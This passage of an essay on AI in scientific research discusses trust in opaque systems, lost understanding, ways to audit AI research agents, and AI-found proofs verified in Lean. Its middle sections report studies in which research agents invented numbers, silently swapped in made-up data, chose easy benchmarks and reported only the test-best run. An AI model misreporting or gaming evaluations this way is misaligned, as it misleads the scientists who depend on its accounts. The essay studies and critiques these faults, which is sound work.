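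Scientists may not be able to depend on AI in the same way. Hardwig also held that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. Heidari and Mohseni make a similar point about understanding. When scientists rely on a human expert, someone in their community understands the work, and they can question that person and hold them to account. If nobody understands an AI's output, there is no such person. Koskinen (2023) had already raised a related problem in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. On the usual view, science depends on trust between people who can answer for what they do, and a system whose workings nobody can follow does not fit that view.

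Ortmann (2025) argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* that AI doesn't create a new problem here. His example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. Its inner workings are largely unintelligible, but researchers have tested how reliable it is. Ortmann thinks biologists don't have to trust AlphaFold2 itself, as long as those tests are convincing and they can trust the people who ran them. So the chain does end with people who have evidence, but that evidence is about the system's record, not why a particular protein folds as it does.

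Philosophers disagree about whether reliability is enough even for knowledge. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's predictions are scientific knowledge because they are trustworthy and scientists have built them into their collective work. *The epistemic cost of opacity* argues that a doctor who follows a reliable but opaque system is lucky to be right, and so doesn't know. Heidari and Mohseni don't need to settle this dispute, because they say that reliability may be enough for knowledge but understanding is a separate aim.

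Their reply works, but it weakens the instrumental reason for understanding well-tested systems, because if Ortmann is right, people can safely use such systems without understanding them. His argument applies only where researchers have established that a system is reliable in the context in question. Biologists can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one, but it is much harder to test whether an AI reliably picks important questions, or whether its first theory in a new field is sound.

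### AI as a member of the community

Perhaps the community that understands science could include AI systems. Krenn and Champion draw on the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory and can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A machine could in principle meet that standard. If AI systems can also explain and criticise claims, their understanding might count towards the community's.

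Heidari and Mohseni reply that an AI's understanding would not be human understanding, and that understanding serves human ends only when humans have it. On its own, this nearly repeats the principle that the objection questions. Their reply is more convincing when they add that people would be acting on a world they could not explain, using claims they could not contest. This problem would largely disappear if an AI passed its understanding on to people, as the proposed Teacher AI would.

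They also say that AI systems do not answer to professional norms, have no reputation to lose and cannot be sanctioned as human members can. They admit that this could change, because communities decide who belongs and who can be responsible, and have changed their minds before. If AI systems gained that standing, the community would have to decide how to share the direction of research with them. The argument does not address whether AI might one day have ends of its own that science should serve. Anyone who thinks it might has a reason to reject the word "human" in the principle.

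### A perfect model of human values

Scientists and funders choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. An AI that knew everyone's values perfectly might choose better. Heidari and Mohseni accept this and welcome systems that collect people's preferences and propose research agendas. But they argue that people partly form their values by deliberating about them. Even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They think the same is true of major decisions about what science should pursue.

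The analogy explains why a correct choice can still lack authority, but it is weak because science has little like an election. A grant panel that overrules the AI today has no mandate from patients or taxpayers, and the AI's proposal might reflect their wishes better than the panel's. Heidari and Mohseni propose making deliberation more inclusive. Until that happens, the argument supports a process that hardly exists, and existing panels keep their power.

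Heidari and Mohseni describe a fairly modest form of human direction. People set the standards for judging an AI's proposals and say openly when they overrule one, but they can delegate many routine choices. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that human judgement can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. A society that keeps this authority will therefore sometimes turn down the better option.

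### Losing understanding without noticing

Scientists have always lost skills as their tools improved. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and *Scientific slop* notes that modern geneticists don't read individual base pairs and astronomers don't grind their own lenses. Heidari and Mohseni see two differences with AI. First, when scientists stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists. Second, earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, but AI can take over the whole cycle, including the criticism that would expose its mistakes.

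The first difference is more important because it gives a community something to check, which is whether anyone still understands the step that the machine has taken over. It also means that many uses of AI are harmless. But this test can only show whether understanding is growing or shrinking, not how much loss is too much. Communities have lived with some loss for centuries, and Heidari and Mohseni agree that nobody should expect complete understanding.

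A community might also fail to notice the loss. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three ways in which scientists who trust AI can overestimate what they understand. In the illusion of explanatory depth, they believe they can explain a phenomenon because they have a model that predicts it very accurately. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe that an AI has no point of view, or represents every point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers.

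The best evidence is for the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something more deeply than they do. In one experiment, people who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, even though they had learned nothing about how it works. People who search the internet for explanations tend to mistake access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated what they knew. None of these studies tested working scientists with AI research agents. Experts may be better at judging their own understanding, although Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists are prone to the same illusion, especially outside their own field.

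They don't expect better models to solve the problem, and they suggest that more human-like systems could make it worse because people would trust them more. This counts against the plan to automate now and understand later, since people who think they already understand a result have little reason to study it.

### Which arguments would expire?

Some arguments for human involvement depend on AI's present faults. People have to recheck an agent's statements while many of them are wrong, but they will have less need to as the error rate falls. The worry that current tools make ideas more alike could also become outdated. Heidari and Mohseni treat it as a reason for caution now, because future systems might deliberately vary their assumptions and methods.

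The argument about correcting failures stays strong for longer, until people can confirm without relying on AI that AI is reliable and pursues human ends. They may be able to do this early for protein structures but late, or never, for new theories about complex systems. If they can, the argument loses much of its weight, as Heidari and Mohseni accept. The benefit that Krenn's group got from Theseus would also shrink if AI could extend its own results without physicists.

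Some of the other arguments hold even if AI is perfectly accurate. An accurate system can still become unavailable, and if a few companies supply the systems that science relies on, their design choices will make some questions easier to pursue than others. Accuracy also doesn't make an AI answerable for its work, because answerability depends on rules that people could change. Scientists would still have illusions of understanding, but these would do less harm, because scientists would be wrong about how much they understand more often than about the world.

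The intrinsic value of understanding and the case for self-determination don't weaken as AI improves. Both require enough people who can explain and contest the findings that matter most, and public control over the largest choices, but they don't require a person at every step of every project. Neither determines how much speed a society should give up for understanding and control. Heidari and Mohseni leave it to each field to decide how far its results may run ahead of its understanding.

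## Can people check what an AI research agent has done?

A field needs to know whether its results are correct, even when it doesn't fully understand them. Scientists usually start by reading the paper. Reading is a weak check on AI research agents, because an agent can write a convincing paper about an experiment that it ran badly or never ran.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first version of The AI Scientist in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked the system, running on a 2024 model, for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven became papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper was about testing a program's accuracy with less computation, by splitting the data into a small number of parts. The plan was to try two, three, four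 and five parts, but the system used two every time and never reran the standard method for comparison. The paper's method then appeared to perform better, which is impossible by design. The system's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious faults.

That evaluation used one small dataset, and its failure rates are now out of date. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 fixed their own coding errors. This makes checking harder in one respect, because an experiment that runs to the end but measures the wrong thing is less obvious than a crash.

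### Four faults that a paper can hide

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for less obvious faults. Both do machine-learning research, in which a program learns from training data and researchers measure its accuracy on a separate test set. An agent can inflate that accuracy by choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, choosing a flattering metric, or running many experiments and reporting the one that did best on the test set.

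The systems might have memorised results on any public dataset, so the team invented a task. The program is given a string of coloured shapes and must determine whether the string follows a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the team gave each one a list of 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, in random order and under meaningless names, and asked it to pick four. The list included the best previous score on each dataset, and these scores were higher for the easier datasets. When Agent Laboratory made a selection, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest level, compared with 18% when the team removed the scores.

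To test for data leakage, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set, so a program that hadn't seen those labels could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had seen them. Neither system had, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had made up, and didn't always disclose it in the paper. The AI Scientist did this in five of its 20 runs, and three of those runs reported a perfect score.

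The test of metrics used two equally reasonable scores, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. The team corrupted the test labels so that one score would look worse. Both systems chose scores arbitrarily, and neither consistently reported only the better one. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape score in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both when the colour score came first. The AI Scientist often substituted measures of its own.

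Selective reporting was the clearest failure. The team took sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and reversed the test results so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. A careful researcher chooses between experiments without looking at the test set, so the reversal should not affect the choice. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist picked the top experiment 82% of the time and never picked the bottom one. Afterward, it picked the same top experiment 31.5% of the time and the bottom one 49%. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. Part of any winning test score is luck, so reporting only the winner exaggerates how well the method works.

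Luo and colleagues then tested how well a language model, acting as an auditor, could find these faults. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the run logs and code. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80%.

The fuller record clearly helps, but the auditor still missed about a fifth of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a particular fault, fewer than a quarter of the projects the auditor flagged would have it. The team planted some of the faults by editing code and logs, and these may be easier to find than natural ones.

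### Audits of newer agents

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 117 computer-science papers, 39 from each of three coding agents. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, level with the average human submission to ICLR 2025. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and results, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points.

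Two members of the team then compared every paper with its files by hand. The numbers or methods in the paper did not match the files in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code, so no single error rate applies to AI-made research. Codex's papers were also the most modest in scope. The team judged 41% of them too small to support much of a conclusion, often because Codex described the work as a pilot study. Newer models from these companies may do better, but the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's study came from models more recent than the ones tested here.

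About a fifth of the statements in Kosmos's reports were wrong, and errors were more common among interpretations than among other statements. Mitchener and colleagues had experts judge 102 statements by doing their own analyses or searching the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The experts confirmed 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis, 82.1% of those based on the literature, and 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. The percentages imply that the sample included just 19 interpretations, so the last figure is rough. Even so, interpretations are usually what readers take away from a paper.

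An agent can also get a correct result and explain it wrongly. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked agents to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by when their light reaches a simulated detector in ice. In seven of 28 attempts, the agent found a measure that worked on its data but defended it with physics that the data contradicted, or claimed that it held in conditions the agent had never tested. Three agents, for example, measured how much of the light arrived in the first part of each event. This separated the particles well at 10 metres, and the agents said this was because electrons produce a sharper early flash. A fixed window of one nanosecond shows that muons produce the sharper flash. The agents' measure depended on how long each event lasted, and the difference had disappeared by 25 metres.

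Eulig proposes testing such a claim under neighbouring conditions, in this case at another distance, to expose claims that are too general. Eulig also recomputed the result with a measure already known to be right, to catch the cases the first check missed. Together, the two checks flagged all seven cases. In new research nobody knows the right measure in advance, so only the first check would be available.

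### What a run log can show

Suppose an agent's paper credits a new method with a gain of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, but the recorded experiments show a smaller gain or none. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) uses this example to explain why a log alone may not help much. The claim is somewhere in the model's generated text, the result is in a file, and nothing connects them. The proposed remedy is to store each claim as a separate record linked to its evidence. A reviewer can then retrieve all the unsupported claims instead of reading every step.

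A chronological log also doesn't show which steps depend on which. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes a graph that connects instructions, data, tool calls and claims. If a dataset turns out to be faulty, reviewers can use the graph to find every claim that relied on it.

An agent's reasons are harder to recover than its actions. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that when The AI Scientist failed, its logs recorded what ran but not the mistakes in reasoning, which evaluators spent hours reconstructing. The decision record can fill part of this gap because in it a person writes down why the group accepted a choice. An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence because the agent may produce it after the fact.

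It also matters who keeps the log, because an agent that writes its own log can leave out the same things it leaves out of the paper. The 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents* concludes that a result is more trustworthy when the agent had to work inside a recording system and an independent party can inspect the record. Most agents rarely expose enough information for such an inspection.

### Three ways to repeat a study

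Scientists use the word "reproducible" in several senses. A result may hold up when someone runs the same code on the same data, analyses the same data afresh, or repeats the experiment to collect new data. Each check can expose faults that the others miss.

Running the same code shows whether it produces the numbers in the paper, but not whether it does what the paper describes. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) list ways in which the code and the paper can differ. For example, an agent may type a result directly into a script, or define a new component that the program never uses. The code may still run perfectly and give the published number, so someone has to read it to notice the problem. Reading alone can't establish that the code ever produced the result, which is why their auditing tool also runs it. They examined 188 agent-made projects and found that 92 lacked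 the evidence for a reliable audit, in 79 cases because a dataset or trained model was unavailable.

Repeating the analysis with another model or prompt shows how much the conclusion depends on the analyst. When 29 human teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 AI analyses of this dataset and two others. They kept the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate the same, but varied the model and the prompt. The analyses often reached different conclusions about whether the hypothesis was true, and in one dataset even about the direction of the effect.

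The prompt had a large influence. Depending on the dataset, agents told to look hard for support found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told the hypothesis was implausible. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible had a much smaller effect. In another test, the researchers gave agents the written method of one human team from the referee study, and the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. A detailed plan therefore removes much of the disagreement, but only if it covers the choices that matter. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from the AI analyses fell outside a fixed list of analytic choices, and that Bertran and colleagues give an example of an unlisted decision changing the conclusion.

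Repeating the experiment is the only one of these methods that tests the data. If a hospital recorded discharge dates wrongly, every reanalysis of its records could reach the same wrong conclusion, but a new trial elsewhere would not repeat the mistake.

Companies regularly change or withdraw models. Code that an agent wrote will usually still run after the agent's model is gone. But if the code itself calls a model, for example to label thousands of documents, withdrawing that model makes an exact rerun impossible, and updating it can change the results even if the code stays the same. Luo and colleagues ran into the problem of withdrawn models with The AI Scientist, which wrote its code using a Claude model that Anthropic deprecated, or marked for withdrawal, in August 2025. Luo and colleagues replaced that model with one from OpenAI, so their findings describe a slightly different system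 from the published one.

When scientists repeat an analysis after the original model has been withdrawn, the main problem is that disagreements are harder to explain. If a new model reaches a different conclusion, nobody can run the old one again to see whether its answer was typical or a fluke. If the new model reaches the same conclusion, that conclusion is better supported. Repeating an experiment doesn't require any particular model if the written method is complete. But if an agent chose each step as results came in, the run log may be the only record of its procedure.

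People can also directly test whether an agent's answers track the evidence by changing the data on purpose. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) uses four synthetic genetics problems in which a known edit to the data changes the right answer by a known amount. Each agent receives the same prompt with each version of the data, and in another condition it receives no data. An agent whose answer stays the same when it should change is not responding to the evidence.

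### Which claims to check first

Few groups can repeat all of an agent's work, so they have to choose which parts to repeat. Suppose an agent reports that a drug shortens hospital stays. The conclusion is sound only if the agent matched patients to the right records, excluded the children, counted each stay from the right date, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and got a result that does not depend on one lucky choice of statistical model. If each of these five conditions is 80% likely to be met and the errors are independent, the chance that the conclusion is sound is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

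If people check and confirm three of the claims, only two remain uncertain, and the probability rises to 0.8², or 0.64. But all three will pass only about half the time (0.8³ is 0.51). Otherwise, the check will find an error.

The order of checking matters when some claims are less reliable than others. Suppose a conclusion needs four data analyses and one interpretation, each as reliable as Kosmos's statements of the same kind. The conclusion holds with probability 0.855⁴ × 0.579, or about 0.31. Confirming one of the analyses raises this to 0.36, while confirming the interpretation raises it to 0.53. Checking a statement that the conclusion doesn't need, such as the number of beds in the hospital, doesn't change the probability. A reviewer who samples statements at random from a long report will spend much of their time on such statements.

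Errors are often correlated. If all five claims about the drug come from one table, and a mistake in the table would make them all wrong, the conclusion holds with probability 0.8, rather than the 0.33 it would have if the errors were independent. One check of the table then covers all five claims, which is a good reason to start with the data preparation on which the rest of a study depends.

Correlated errors do harm when a group treats agreement as evidence. Two agents that are each wrong 20% of the time will both be wrong only 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they make exactly the same mistakes. In that case, the second agent's agreement makes the group more confident but no more likely to be right.

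### Overseeing many studies at once

Even well-chosen checks take time, and agents can write papers faster than people can read them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), from the company Analemma, produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or about one every 2.3 hours.

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool for supervising such a collection. The tool displays the papers with their reviews and scores in linked charts, but it doesn't test whether any claim is true. One chart places papers with similar content close together. Others show which criticisms tend to occur together, how topics and faults change over time, and which research areas score worst. A language model extracts the criticisms from the reviews, and people check them and sort them into standard categories. Another chart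 plots each paper's review score against its novelty to help a scientist decide what to read first. AIMC estimates novelty from how rare the paper's keywords are in the collection.

Pal and Mueller tried it on 103 FARS papers. About three quarters scored between 5 and 6 out of 10, a range they label acceptable. Weak comparisons with other methods, missing related work and poor statistics were more common among papers that scored below 5. Over time, criticisms of missing detail in the methods became less common in the reviews, while criticisms of testing on too narrow a range of problems became more common. A person reading papers one by one could easily miss patterns like these, and a developer could use them to improve the system.

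This was a demonstration by the tool's developers, and no domain experts have formally evaluated it. A bigger problem is that the scores come from PaperReview.ai, the same automated reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested on 200 human papers. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones on average, but the gap in the automated scores was only 0.25. The rejected papers averaged 5.34, which counts as acceptable in AIMC. PaperReview.ai also receives only the manuscript, so AIMC's charts can't show a fault that appears only in the code. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the reviews may compound, and they suggest adding experiment logs in future versions. For now, AIMC can help people decide where to look, but a good score doesn't justify skipping a paper.

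### Can AI do the checking?

Some AI checkers do much better when they have the full record. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves its state after every step, along with separate audit agents that scientists can question about the work. An audit agent can trace a claim to its evidence, rerun an analysis or continue from an earlier state. In one study, human reviewers using audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as reviewers checking by hand. The reviewers without audit agents had only the paper and code, so part of the difference may come from the fuller record. The audit agents also discovered that the research system had gained access to the test set. The team traced the fault to the round responsible, returned to an earlier state, blocked the access and reran the affected work.

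Other results are less encouraging. Bertran and colleagues used an AI auditor to screen analyses by AI agents, and it rejected about a third of them, including 57% of those from agents given the most biased prompt. But the prompts still shifted the conclusions of the analyses that passed. Each analysis could be defensible by itself, so an auditor that sees them one at a time can't tell if someone ran fifty and kept the one with the most convenient result.

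The checker may also miss the same errors as the author. Three leading models failed to find the error in Hsu's physics paper until Oppenheim pointed them towards it, and Zhang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were too generous to agents' papers even when they could see the code. Bisht and colleagues argue that adding a critic to an AI system only reorders ideas that the underlying model has already produced. This is a good objection to critics that only choose between answers, but it applies less to an auditor that runs code or opens a data file, because the outcome then depends on something outside the model.

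Imperfect checks also help less than error-free ones would. Suppose an auditor with the overall error rates that Luo and colleagues measured passes three of the five claims about the hospital drug. The probability that the conclusion is correct rises from 0.33 to about 0.51, compared with 0.64 if the checks were error-free. Even the 0.51 figure assumes that the auditor's errors are independent of the agent's. Agreement with an official answer does not always prove a result correct either. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* identified 22 biology benchmark questions that could be settled with the supplied data, and for four of them the original data did not support the benchmark's answer.

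Kong and colleagues conclude that more automation can hide faults instead of removing them. Whether it does seems to depend on the task. AI checkers already save people a lot of work in comparing a paper with its code, numbers and references, where the record contains the answer. There is much less evidence that they can judge whether a study measured the right thing or what its results mean, and Kosmos also made the most errors in its interpretations. A research group can test its checker by planting errors among sound results and counting the misses and false alarms. The group should also check by hand a random sample of the work that the checker passed, because people can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of.

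## What if a result is proved correct but nobody understands it?

Mathematics has a more reliable check than most sciences, because a computer can confirm every step of a proof even when no person can explain why the theorem is true. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had generated, according to MathHelm (2026), a new forum for discussing AI-generated papers. Many of the results came with computer-checkable proofs in Lean, so mathematicians can be confident of theorems that few if any of them have had time to understand.

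### What a Lean proof establishes

A Lean proof consists of a theorem statement and an argument for it. The statement uses precise definitions, mostly from a shared library called Mathlib. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the argument follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the whole argument and has no bugs, the formal statement follows from the axioms, and nobody needs to read the argument to confirm this.

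Someone still needs to read the formal statement, because the kernel can't check whether it expresses the theorem mathematicians had in mind. One loose definition can turn a famous open problem into one that is easy or already solved.

The invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic's Claude settled in December 2026, is a good example because its exact wording matters so much. It concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator moves the points of such a space without stretching any length by more than a fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it, and closed if it contains all its limit points. The question is whether every such operator has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has none.

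*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) expands the definitions in the formal statement to see what they require. The statement requires a Hilbert space. This matters because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already constructed counterexamples in the 1980s on Banach spaces, a broader class where angles need not be defined. If the statement had required only a Banach space, the proof could have been valid without settling anything new.

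The result would also be false without the word "closed", because every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has some invariant subspace that isn't closed. When the auditors deleted the condition, Lean rejected the proof. They also proved in Lean that the altered claim is false.

A formal proof can also contain gaps. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets authors postpone part of an argument, and authors can add their own axioms. The auditors traced all 55,855 definitions and lemmas behind the main theorems and found no placeholders and no axioms beyond three standard ones. They rebuilt the proof on a separate system and ran it through three checkers written in different programming languages. All three accepted the proof, and one rejected a copy from which the auditors had withheld an axiom.

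Agreement among the three checkers makes a kernel bug very unlikely. But they all worked from the same statement, so they could not have detected whether it was the wrong one. Only the reading of the definitions addresses that. Together the checks leave little doubt that the theorem is true, and two preprints from 2023 that reached the opposite conclusion must be wrong. The checks don't explain how Claude's operator avoids having an invariant subspace. To explain that, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step account of the construction within days.

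### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians argued about a similar case in the 1970s. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer, which checked more cases than any person could. Heidari and Mohseni describe the debate over whether Appel and Haken had proved the theorem or merely shown that it was true. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program that checked the cases. An AI's proof may have no strategy that anyone understands.

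A proof that nobody understands is a problem only if proofs are supposed to do more than certify theorems. Heidari and Mohseni trace the view that the point of proof is human understanding to William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. They add that checking a proof line by line may not provide that understanding. A mathematician who confirms each step can still not know why the result holds, and has then learned about as much as if a reliable person had told them it was true.

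### The 3SUM and APSP conjectures

Turning a correct AI proof into one that people understand can take a lot of work. One example is a 2026 discovery that settled two conjectures in theoretical computer science about how fast a program can solve certain problems.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as 7, −3 and −4 do. Testing every triple in a list of n numbers takes about n³ steps, and the textbook method takes about n². The 3SUM conjecture was that no method could reduce the exponent 2 by any fixed amount. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points, and the APSP conjecture was that no method could reduce that exponent by any fixed amount either.

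Most of the evidence for the 3SUM and APSP conjectures was that many researchers had tried for decades to find faster methods, without success. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch contrasts this with the case for P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in the field. A fast solution to any NP-complete problem would give fast solutions to every problem in the huge class NP, which makes it hard to believe that one exists. No comparable theorem supported the 3SUM or APSP conjecture.

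Researchers still built a good deal on them through reductions. A reduction translates one problem into another, so that a fast method for the second also solves the first quickly. Researchers had reduced 3SUM or APSP to other problems to argue that those other problems must be hard too.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) explains that both conjectures turned out to be false. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead came up with the new algorithm, in a session that produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input. In September 2026, Anthropic showed the result to Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT under a confidentiality agreement.

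The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would by itself reduce the number of steps by about 1%, but the algorithm's huge fixed overhead would cancel that gain. The result is important because it refutes the conjectures and because existing reductions turn the one new method into faster methods for dozens of other problems.

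Known reductions turn both problems into a question about a network with two large groups of points and one small group. For selected pairs of points from the large groups, a program must decide whether the two share a neighbour in the small group. This amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers and reading off selected entries of the result. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a fast way to multiply such tables, which splits the job into a branching tree of tiny multiplications. His method computes every entry, while Claude's algorithm skips the branches that lead only to unwanted entries. When few entries are wanted, the program can skip a large part of the tree, because each entry needs only one tiny multiplication of its own and shares the rest with many other entries. This saving isn't obvious, since nearly every branch might have led to a wanted entry.

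### Making the proof readable

The proof that Alman and Vassilevska Williams received was correct, but non-experts could not have read it. It used more abstract algebra than it needed, omitted many citations and rederived some steps already in the literature. The two researchers removed the algebra and described the method in elementary terms. They replaced Claude's reduction with published ones, which connected the result to what the field already knew, and explained the earlier work it built on. They also left out some slightly faster algorithms because those were much more complicated.

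They also added mathematics of their own. They showed how to remove the random choices that Claude's algorithm relied on, and developed a version that prepares the tables in advance and then answers questions about single entries as they arrive. Claude helped write the paper, make the figures and check details, and they take full responsibility for the paper.

After the paper was complete, an internal Anthropic model wrote formal proofs in Lean of the paper's main results for whole numbers, along with every earlier result they depend on. These proofs don't cover the paper's extension to real numbers, so a reader who wants to be sure of that part still has to follow the human argument.

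Others soon understood the result well enough to improve on it. Karingula and Lovett used swarms of AI agents to find a simpler version of the central method, cutting its explanation from about 18 pages to 7. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) then presented a different algorithm for 3SUM that takes about five pages to describe and uses no matrix multiplication.

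Their method treats each number as the set of positions where its binary form has a 1. The numbers 5 (101) and 2 (010) share none of these positions, so adding them involves no carrying, and the set for their sum, 7 (111), combines the two sets. Most pairs of numbers do overlap, so the algorithm randomly scrambles the numbers in a way that preserves sums, and repeats this until the right pair probably doesn't overlap. It then combines the sets using a well-known procedure that is easy to restrict to the wanted answers.

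The new approach also refutes the corresponding conjecture about sums of five numbers, seven numbers and every larger odd count, a question that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open. Chan and colleagues had not been aiming for this result. An anonymous user had also posted an AI-generated 3SUM solution, verified in Lean, that seems to rest on the same idea of combining sets. Chan and colleagues point out that it has no human-written explanation. Both versions establish that 3SUM has a faster algorithm, but other researchers can also learn from the explained version how to reuse the idea.

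### How close people had come

Vassilevska Williams recognised Claude's approach because she had thought of it herself. In 2019 three other researchers had proposed conjectures about a related problem, in which a program receives a hint about its data before the data arrive. She was convinced the conjectures were false and thought pruning a fast multiplication method would refute them. She tried this on one well-known family of methods, and her doctoral student Shyan Akmal tried a few more. None of them worked, and Akmal's notes sat untouched from March 2023. Claude succeeded by applying the same approach to a method in Coppersmith's 1982 paper.

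She then tested whether two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, could have finished the job. She gave each one Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper with the 2019 conjectures, and told it not to use the internet. Fable 5.1 refuted the conjectures in about 20 minutes and Opus 5.5 in about 27. In a second prompt, she asked about the network problem, and the models solved it in about 31 and 45 minutes. It then follows from known reductions that the 3SUM and APSP conjectures are false. When she asked the models to draw that conclusion themselves, both did but doubted it because it seemed too surprising to be true.

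Without the notes, neither model could refute the 2019 conjectures in three attempts, although each still had Coppersmith's paper and was told to use one of its methods. In one attempt, Fable 5.1 concluded that the method probably could not produce a refutation.

Vassilevska Williams concludes that her group was about an hour of Claude's time away from the result. The test supports a slightly weaker claim, because she ran the successful version only once with each model and chose Coppersmith's paper after learning that it contained the method that works. Anthropic's internal model also reached the answer without her guidance, so a strong enough system did not need the notes. But the notes made the difference for the models that other researchers can use. They described an idea that two people understood and had written down after it failed, and they helped those models more than the key technical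 paper did.

### Labels and four rules

Few AI-generated proofs will get this much attention from specialists. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want the scientific record to show which verified findings people understand, and they propose four rules for managing the gap between verification and understanding.

Under the labelling rule, a paper that reports a result found by AI must state whether any human can explain why the result holds. Heidari and Mohseni prefer this to asking how people used AI, which colleagues can't check.

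Hexagon, an online archive for mathematics, already has a label of this kind. One entry is Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refutes another major conjecture about the limits of computation. It carries the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts", and a statement that Claude found the core algorithm with no human input. The second label is more informative than a yes or no, but it doesn't specify which parts people understand. Hexagon does not peer-review the works it accepts or judge whether they are correct, so readers should not treat its labels as certified.

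Under the dependence rule, anyone whose argument relies on a finding nobody understands has to say so. An example from theoretical computer science suggests that such record-keeping can work. Researchers who relied on the 3SUM or APSP conjecture had stated the assumption, so when both conjectures failed, Alman and Vassilevska Williams could list which results had lost their support. For example, it is now an open question whether a program can tell in much less than n² steps if three of n points lie on one line. A conjecture is less secure than a verified theorem, but the records would work in the same way. They would be harder to keep in fields with less formal arguments.

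The third rule is to treat building understanding as research in its own right, which funders pay for and universities credit. The difficulty at present is credit. Vassilevska Williams is reluctant to submit her paper to STOC, a leading conference in the field, because her colleagues disagree so strongly about who deserves recognition for such work. But mathematicians are creating places for this work. MathHelm is one, and Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes another, where mathematicians would examine, correct and attribute AI-generated results.

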